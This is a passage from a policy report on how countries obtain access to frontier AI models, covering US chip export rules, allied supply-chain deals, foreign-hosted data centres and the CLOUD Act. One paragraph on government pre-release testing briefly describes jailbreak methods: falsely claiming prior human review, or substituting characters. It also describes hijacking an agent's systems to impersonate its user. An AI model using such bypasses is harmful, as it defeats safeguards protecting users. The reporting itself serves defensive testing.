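| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by voluntary agreement | Lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June; did not receive Mythos 5.1; reportedly regained early access in October |
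| Organisations in Japan, India and other countries | Had Mythos for cyber defence before 12 June | Lost it with everyone else; American institutions got it back first |
| European Union | Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses OpenAI's cyber models | Was still seeking access to Mythos in mid-June; obtained no guarantee of future access |
| France, Germany, Poland | National cyber agencies work with OpenAI | Access is for vetted defenders |
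| NATO | Core institutions use OpenAI's cyber models | Access is for authorised security work |
| Singapore | The government had no direct access to Mythos in May | |

Financial regulators were among the first to worry about being left out. Yadav reports that Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access to Mythos, and that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national cyber agency on 23 April. In Singapore, the minister Tan Kiat How told parliament not to assume the country would always have early access to every frontier model. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried instead that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a systemic risk. None of these institutions could compel Anthropic to grant access to anyone.

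The EU did better with OpenAI. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and fixes for all four are now public, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). In a wider review, ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for EU institutions, examined 27 software projects with several AI models. The projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 potential issues as genuine. These results are good for defenders, although the review covered source code, not live systems. Because ENISA and CERT-EU tried several models, they should have some idea of what they would lose by switching models.

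On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was working with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The users are "trusted defenders" who may review software, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test fixes. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that month with OpenAI's help.

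*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the time of NATO's July summit in Ankara, by contrast, Washington was deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models, and the allies argued about it only on the sidelines. The November arrangement gives the alliance's core institutions access without settling which member governments qualify. It also does little for a hospital or power company in a member country. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* mentions no commitment about how long the access will last. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said it would use its data on consumption and costs to "evaluate competing solutions". That comparison would also help the agency if OpenAI ever had to withdraw.

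### What became of the G7 plan

The "trusted partners" plan began at a dinner on 15 June, when delegates at the G7 summit in Evian raised the idea of wider access with US representatives, chiefly Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The plan was therefore still vague about who would get access, its most important point, and the leaders left without agreeing on it.

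The EU then sought access on its own. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, and first asked for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he did not get even an informal promise. Reiners adds that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7. This is slightly overstated, because the Commerce Department lifted the June order and the White House reportedly relaxed its limits on British testing two days before he wrote. But he is right that the discussion at Evian produced no general scheme. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on AI supply chains that promised cooperation against theft, smuggling and economic coercion.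 VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions no promise of access to models.

### Influence without a veto

Governments test models before release by agreement with the companies. In the United States, a team of government scientists, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 the government added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. Rozen and Godoy describe some of the results in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Working with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic patched both weaknesses. Working with OpenAI, CAISI found a way to take over the computer systems that ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate the user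 on other websites.

Anthropic changed its product after testing because it agreed that the flaws needed fixing. If it had disagreed, CAISI would have had no power of its own to stop the release. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict a company by sending it an "is informed" letter. AISI does similar work for a government that has no such power over an American company.

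This became obvious in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an official's reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

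Anthropic had not given AISI its latest model, Mythos 5.1, which only a set of American organisations could use. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House's request to the two companies therefore did not end British testing, but it showed that the timing of AISI's access depended on the US government.

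Washington reportedly backed down within about three weeks. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the story to the Telegraph and reports that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

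Britain could pass a law banning the sale of any model AISI has not tested. That would give Britain a veto over its own market, but attackers elsewhere could still use a blocked model, and British hospitals could not use it to defend themselves. The EU's legal power to evaluate models also covers only models offered on its own market. To stop a release everywhere, a market state has to convince either the provider or the provider's home state.

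### Middle powers as trusted verifiers

Some scholars think this kind of expertise could give countries outside the United States and China more standing than their size or computing power would suggest. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the opacity of AI models shifts influence to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Even someone who holds a model's weights may be unable to work out why it gave a particular answer, so regulators turn to audits, certificates and incident reports, much as they approved drugs on the evidence of clinical trials without fully understanding how the drugs worked. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or commitments, so a technically able country with ties to both could do it for them, and each would have a reason to keep that country on good terms.

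Tran applies the theory to South Korea, Singapore and India. Singapore fits it best. It published a model governance framework in 2019, and its certificates are influential in South-East Asia because much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres. India has worked more on the language of global agreements. For example, it used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift discussion towards development. South Korea's leverage comes mostly from its memory chips, which have little to do with verification. Tran does not show any of the three countries gaining influence by testing a frontier model, and the paper does not claim to offer a full causal theory.

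More seriously, a verifier needs access to the models it tests. Singapore's government did not have Mythos in May, and Britain, with a much larger testing operation, could not count on getting Mythos 5.1. A verifier of American models therefore needs the American government's consent. China would have little reason to trust the findings of an institute to which Washington can deny access. China could also deny the same institute access to its own companies' models.

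The United States and China may also prefer to deal with each other directly. VOA reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss with China at November's Asia-Pacific summit how to warn each other of safety problems and share testing methods. A channel they had discussed in September for reporting serious incidents was not yet working, so there may still be room for a go-between. But Trump had called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", which does not suggest much demand for a go-between.

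A weaker version of Tran's argument is more plausible. Companies value good testers, and AISI's skill probably helped it obtain GPT-6 Astra early and gave Narayan something to bargain with. A country that tests models well can gain information and sometimes a say in how a provider builds its safeguards, but it still needs some other protection against losing access.

### What an access guarantee would contain

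Reiners wants the United States to guarantee access outright to keep Europeans from looking for other suppliers. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, proposes framework agreements between governments and developers that would cover the government's own use and the terms on which local companies buy. He separates three risks: the supplier may raise prices or sell a weaker version, it may ration supply, or it may cut the customer off. The ability to change providers addresses the first. He recommends buying inference from several companies in several countries to address the second, because nobody can stockpile inference. An agreement with the developer alone would not cover the third, so the developer's home state has to make promises too.

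The US government would have to publish its criteria for deciding which models need restriction and which foreign users qualify. It could keep the NSA's benchmark classified, since there are good reasons not to give attackers a list of what a model can do, and still publish the conditions that a hospital or a national cyber agency must meet.

Hogue-Spears advises companies to require providers, by contract, to warn them of a suspension "as soon as the law permits". The qualification is necessary because an order may forbid the provider to say anything. A guarantee between governments could fill this gap by requiring the home state to tell its partner no later than it tells the provider. In June, even a few hours' notice would have let European organisations switch to another model before the weekend.

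Critical services would need more than a warning. The two governments could agree on a register of hospitals, banks, power networks and similar users that would keep their existing model while officials investigate a problem, perhaps with some functions switched off. This would have worked for Fable 5, because the dispute concerned cyber capabilities that a hospital ward does not use when summarising patients' records. It would work less well for Mythos 5, because the service it provided was finding software flaws. The agreement should also reserve computing capacity for registered users because, as Leicht points out, an exporter can always plead a shortage. The White House had already cited compute when it objected to adding Glasswing members.

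It would also help to require equal treatment, so that approved foreign users lose a model only when comparable American users do. Both groups lost access in June, but foreign users cannot count on that happening again, because Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer notes.

Disputes would need a joint panel that could rule within days. The panel could not force the US government to restore a service, but the parties could agree in advance on the consequences of a breach, such as compensation or the partner's right to suspend one of its own concessions.

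The last element of the guarantee is a copy of the weights on the partner's territory, in a secure data centre that the partner controls. Only this element would keep working if the home state broke all the others. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the provider would have to hand over its most valuable asset and the US government would have to permit the export.

### Whether a supplier would honour it in a crisis

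Leicht accepts that a dependent country cannot entirely escape the risk that a supplier state would ignore any such promise when it mattered most. He thinks a complete cut-off is unlikely because it would ruin the exporting state's credibility and its companies' foreign business for years. Reiners agrees that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies.

Both mainly discuss deliberate coercion, whereas the interruptions of June and September came from officials who were worried about security and changed course within weeks. A guarantee could have shortened or softened these disputes even if nobody would rely on it in a war. The objection therefore shows only that a country should not plan its defence around a guarantee.

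The record of earlier promises is still discouraging. After the United States tightened its chip controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. In mid-2025, as Tran recounts, the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. The exemptions were favours, and Washington could withdraw them at its discretion. A reciprocal agreement should be more durable, but probably only if the partner has something the supplier needs, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines.

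Access to weights held abroad would not depend on the supplier's good faith, but storing them there creates a security problem. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the leading companies cannot stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Each copy abroad would be another target, and Washington could reasonably refuse to allow copies of a model like Mythos 5. It might allow a model one generation behind the best for the services on the register. A hospital could keep using that model to summarise records for years, but a national cyber agency would be worse off because its attackers may have a newer one.

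## US chip export rules and the countries that buy the chips

A country that wants to depend less on foreign AI providers has to buy chips, because even a copy of a model's weights is useless without them, and the US government can limit how many it buys. American companies design most AI chips, and US export law covers many of those chips even when they are made in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made abroad can need US permission if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them.

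In January 2025 the Biden administration used export controls to limit how many chips about 120 countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced the limits. The policy that replaced them leaves most of those countries freer to buy chips, but some no longer know how many they can get.

### The diffusion framework of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. They could also bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". BIS therefore wanted to keep chips from adversaries and also to influence where the largest clusters of them went worldwide.

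The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three groups. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived by AGORA, lists 18 favoured allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips for domestic use without a national cap. BIS would by default deny licences for the most restricted group, which comprised Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

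The middle group contained all the remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). BIS would normally approve export licences for each country up to a national cap and refuse any beyond it. The group included close American partners such as Israel, Singapore and Poland. Ten EU members were in the favoured group and seventeen were outside it.

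### How many chips a country could have had

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A middle-group country could therefore have had:

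790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts a country's cap at 50,000 advanced GPUs. A government could double its cap to 100,000 by aligning its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every country in the group, so Malta could have had one H100 for every 11 residents, and India one for every 28,000.

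If all 50,000 chips ran together at 40% of their top speed, they would do 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS wanted to control the weights of models trained with more than that, so the cap was not trivial by the standards of early 2025. But with servers and cooling, a country's three-year allowance of 50,000 H100s would draw roughly 70 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power used by one of the largest AI data centres of 2026, which draw close to 1,000 megawatts each. Those data centres also use newer chips that do more computation per watt.

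The cap would hardly have affected small buyers. A company or university in the middle group could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, far more than a hospital needs to summarise its patients' records.

Large buyers could avoid the cap through company-level authorisations. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for an authorised company did not count towards the national total. With a "national" authorisation, a company could install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027, more than six times the cap. A "universal" authorisation, open only to companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured allies, let a company install chips in most of the world. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States or the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7%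 in any single country in the middle group. American companies with this authorisation also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

A Brazilian cloud company that wanted a national authorisation would first have needed its government to reach an agreement with the US government. The company would then have had to show that it did not depend on advanced Chinese chips, report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year, and let American officials inspect its records on site. It could have lost its authorisation if either government ended the agreement. An American cloud company with a universal authorisation could have built in Brazil more easily. Brazil's simplest way to get a large amount of compute would therefore have been to let an American company own it, which would have done little to reduce Brazil's dependence.

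### The control on model weights

The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the threshold would have risen as the best open-weight model improved, since there was little point in controlling models weaker than one anyone could download.

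BIS would have presumed against allowing exports of controlled model weights to any user based outside the United States and the 18 allies. But an American company could still have run the model in its own secure data centre in a middle-group country, and BIS did not restrict ordinary use over the internet. A hospital in Lisbon could have used a model running in a nearby data centre, but the Portuguese government could not have expected permission to keep a copy in case access was cut off.

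The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained on American chips. If a French developer had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France, it would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a company in Poland, and BIS would probably have refused.

### What replaced the tiers

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. The diplomatic objection was serious, given how the rule had classified Poland and Israel. But so was the worry about chips passing through third countries, since by Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought chips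 equivalent to thirteen national caps into China through 2025.

BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. Model weights were therefore still on the control list when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June, although officials had instructions not to enforce that control.

The Trump administration negotiated large chip purchases with individual governments, most prominently in the Gulf. It also created the American AI Exports Program to promote "full-stack" packages, which combine American chips, models and other layers of the supply chain. One of the programme's aims, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers would depend on the United States instead. A call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) was open from 1 April to 30 June, and the Commerce Department intended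 to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that the administration had announced new financing for such exports, including a World Bank fund, before the call opened. Foreign governments can buy packages through the programme, but it does not entitle them to a particular number of chips.

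The general rule that replaced the framework came in November 2026. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, so a government that wants better terms may have to persuade officials beyond the Commerce Department. The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another restricted country. TechCrunch estimates that this is about 750 H100s, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

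The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) to the roughly 40 to which exports of advanced chips already required a licence, because it saw a higher risk that buyers there would pass chips on. US-based companies are exempt in these five countries if they meet reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates has a separate regime with an exception for pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

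| Buyer's location | Framework of January 2025 (never enforced) | Rules in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No national cap | No licence in most cases |
| Portugal | About 50,000 H100s by 2027, or double with government assurances | No licence in most cases |
| Brazil | Same as Portugal | Licence required, except for US-based companies |
| China | Presumption of denial | Licence required; case-by-case review for certain chips since January 2026 |

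Portugal gained from the change. It no longer has a cap, and its main restriction is on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Buyers in Brazil did not need licences for these chips until November 2026, when BIS began requiring them. BIS filed that rule three days before it took effect and invited comments afterwards. Under the 2025 framework, Brazilian planners would have known the size of the country's ration and how to double it, and companies would have had four months to prepare.

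The published tiers had drawbacks, since BIS had not set caps for any year after 2027 and most licences for these chips would have lasted only one year. A government with money, cheap energy or influence in Washington may also do better by negotiating than it would have under the cap. But a poorer country has less to bargain with, and without a published cap it would struggle to show that Washington has treated it unfairly.

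The new rule also applies to chips that are already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts renting too much of its computing power to a restricted company needs American authorisation, even if it bought the chips years earlier. The chips would keep working without that authorisation, but the owner would risk losing future supplies. BIS can also add more countries to the licensing list, and the Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions in response to governments that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced a change to the country's own law that would require data centres there to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This information should help Malaysia reassure the US government.

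### Pax Silica and the US-China dialogue

On 15 November 2026, the day BIS announced the new rule, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea from the Indo-Pacific; Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates from the Middle East; and the United Kingdom. The declaration came out of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began with seven countries in December 2025 and had grown to 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

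The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed that they should work together to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and data networks. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The signatories also supported coordinated efforts against economic coercion and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five.

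The declaration does not oblige the United States to sell chips to its partners, consult them before changing export rules or submit disputes to a panel. The United States imposed a licence requirement on Singapore the day Singapore signed. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers without existing American approval also faced immediate disruption because they could not qualify for the easier "authorised" status in the new rule. For now, the declaration gives partners a forum for complaints. It also recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which the working groups may eventually turn into a firmer commitment.

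Countries outside Pax Silica have less chance to influence its rules. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the pact's signing by criticising "exclusive groupings". But Beijing has its own exclusive arrangement with Washington. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI that includes no other state, and Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen within days of the signing.

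Other countries could benefit from that dialogue, particularly if the two governments warn each other about dangerous incidents before they spread. But neither has to pass the warning on to a country whose hospitals use the affected model. The two could also trade chips for concessions on other issues. In January 2026, BIS had already relaxed its policy on exporting certain chips to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Because memory is scarce, selling more chips to Chinese buyers could reduce the supply for other buyers.

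### Chokepoints held by allies

The United States also depends on its allies. The Netherlands supplies EUV machines, Taiwan supplies advanced chips, South Korea supplies memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and specialised machines that chip factories use. These countries might therefore seem able to stop Washington from rationing their compute by threatening to ration their own exports in return.

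The best evidence for this is the 2025 list of favoured allies, which included all four countries. Israel, Poland and Singapore were also American partners, but none of them controlled a comparable link in the chip supply chain, and BIS put them in the middle group. The four may have been listed because they were trusted allies with good export controls, so the list does not prove that their chokepoints helped. But it would have been awkward for Washington to cap Taiwan's imports of chips that Taiwan makes.

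Actually using a chokepoint against the United States would be much harder. If the Dutch government stopped exports of EUV machines, factories would keep using the ones they had, at least until they needed parts or servicing. The machines contain important American parts, including a light source that ASML makes in California, so Washington could retaliate. ASML would also lose nearly all its EUV customers, because the machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Taiwan could do damage faster by holding back chips, but it relies on the United States for its defence.

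US allies have usually used their chokepoints against countries other than the United States. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Japan cited weak South Korean export controls, while South Korea saw retaliation for court rulings about forced labour during the Second World War. The restrictions caused alarm and expense, but South Korean factories kept running. Japan's chokepoint weakened once companies started looking for substitutes, and they found other suppliers or developed their own. Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023.

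The Netherlands has used its chokepoint mostly in support of American policy. It did not let ASML ship EUV machines to China after Washington lobbied against the sale in 2019, and it added controls on some older machines in 2023. IO+ reports that Congress is adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which would further restrict sales and servicing of ASML's immersion machines, an older technology than EUV, for Chinese customers. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the measure. Dutch consent still matters to Washington, which has spent years asking for it. But the dispute is over what a Dutch company may sell to China, and the Dutch government has not publicly threatened to withhold anything from American customers.

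China has used a supply chokepoint against the United States. In December 2024 it banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in retaliation for American chip restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. China also processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and has suspended its controls on them only until 10 January 2027, which gives it leverage in talks with Washington. An American ally with a similar chokepoint would have to risk its security to use it this way.

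Allied chokepoints therefore give limited leverage. A country that holds one can gain a say in joint controls against China, and Washington is probably more reluctant to ration that country's compute. But a chokepoint would not restore access to a blocked model within days, and the great majority of countries don't have one.

### How the Cold War allies shared control

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and, later, China. COCOM was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own law. Decisions needed unanimity, so the United States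 could not add a machine to the common list without persuading the country that made it.

In June 1982 President Reagan unilaterally extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. The foreign direct product rule now covers chips from Taiwan in much the same way. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The Europeans could defy him partly because their companies already had the technology and could keep making equipment with it. A European cloud company is in a weaker position because it needs new chips from Nvidia every year.

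COCOM also depended on every member's honesty. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, which broke COCOM's rules. COCOM closed in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also maintains common lists, but each member decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale.

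A new COCOM for AI chips would give the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea a formal vote on the common rules, which Pax Silica does not. The United States would have to accept delays and occasional vetoes, and it has little reason to do so while its own law reaches most of the supply chain. COCOM also shared power only among its members. Brazil was not one of them and would probably have no vote in a new committee either, so it would still need permission to buy chips.

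## Foreign-owned data centres and clouds on national territory

A country that struggles to get licences for advanced chips can invite in a foreign company that already has them. The data centre then uses the country's land and power grid, and the country, as host state, gains authority over the building. But it still needs the company's cooperation and the permission of the company's home state to keep the service running.

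### Stargate UAE

The largest project of this kind is a campus in Abu Dhabi for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion.

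Most of the UAE campus has not been built yet. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus, were due by the end of the year, with progress unclear. An executive at a state AI company was more positive in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, which describes those 200 megawatts as almost finished. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reported in October 2025 that the rest had no confirmed completion dates.

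Khazna, a developer owned by the Emirati AI company G42, is building the Stargate data centre in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computing cluster with Nvidia's chips, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. The first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips, twice the national cap in the export framework that the Trump administration abandoned.

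The two governments reportedly reached a preliminary deal in 2025 for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. This split applies to imports into the whole country and does not determine how much of Stargate's computing time Emirati hospitals and ministries will get. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, but even that much capacity would not give any of them a right to use it.

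In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* adds that the UAE must match investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure and prevent others from diverting or misusing the technology.

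In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its chip rules for the UAE but kept the general licence requirement. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, no longer need licences for advanced chips there. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, have the same exemption for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027 according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that they must then become "U.S. companies" or ask for approval, which the department would decide case by case. The American operators thus have more secure access to chips in Abu Dhabi than G42, the Emirati company building the site.

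If Washington ordered OpenAI to stop serving Emirati users, the UAE could seize the machines on its territory. Emirati engineers could probably run open-weight models on them, but they could not count on keeping OpenAI's models, which the company could encrypt or delete remotely. American companies would also stop sending new chips. The UAE can therefore threaten OpenAI with a serious loss, but carrying out the threat would probably end the partnership.

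Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, appears to recognise the problem of remote control. He says in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access. A host state can demand logs of that access as a condition of operating. It would then know when an engineer abroad had changed something, but not necessarily how the change affected the model.

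The war with Iran revealed another risk of hosting. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

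The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that officials now plan to spread the later phases across several locations, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 says work is progressing as planned. The National points out that each extra site needs its own grid connection and cooling, and that large training runs work best with the chips close together. A hospital that had kept its only copy of patients' records in one of the damaged data centres would have been safer with a second copy abroad.

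### Data embassies and Saudi Arabia's draft law

Estonia keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, on its own servers in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg state. It suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and worries about a Russian invasion, and the copies would let its government keep working if it lost its systems at home. The two countries agreed to set up this "data embassy" in 2017. Their agreement makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

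Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would turn this idea into an industry. The Saudi communications regulator published it for comment in April 2025, and it remains a draft. It provides for three types of hub:

- A private hub is a data centre that a foreign government uses exclusively, under its own law. This is the closest to Estonia's arrangement.
- In an extended hub, a commercial operator runs the data centre and the foreign government's law applies to it. Like a private hub, it requires an agreement between the two governments.
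- A virtual hub is for ordinary customers. A provider in Saudi Arabia stores their content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi cabinet has designated. That state's courts could give the provider orders about the content, and Saudi courts would help to enforce them.

If the Saudi cabinet designated France, a hospital in Lyon could store records in Riyadh under French law, which would give it legal protection against Saudi demands for the data. But Saudi Arabia would still control the electricity and the police, and its government could withdraw from the arrangement or break it. Luxembourg could do the same with the Estonian data it hosts, but both countries belong to the EU and NATO and have much more to lose from a dispute.

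Saudi Arabia would gain investment and some influence over the countries whose data it held. Under the draft, an American company that ran a hub would still be subject to American orders.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches data in Europe

The US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act grew out of a dispute over a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American investigators served the company with a warrant for the emails in 2013. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law by passing the Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

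Suppose that an American cloud company stores the Lyon hospital's files in a Paris data centre, and the FBI wants an employee's messages for a fraud investigation:

1. The investigators ask an American judge for a warrant. To get the content of messages, they normally have to show probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime.
2. They serve the warrant on the company in the United States. They do not need permission from a French court, and nobody has to enter the building in Paris.
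3. The company must hand over the messages if they are within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Its engineers can copy them over the network.
4. The company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The act gives it a specific right to object that disclosure would break foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For France, the company would have to rely on a more general doctrine, under which American courts weigh foreign interests.
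5. A judge can forbid the company to tell the hospital about the warrant.

The act applies according to who controls the data, so the location of the data centre matters little. A University of Cologne legal opinion for the German interior ministry, cited in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, concluded that American companies can be required to disclose data held in EU data centres. European data-protection law restricts such disclosures, so a company could break one law by obeying the other. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

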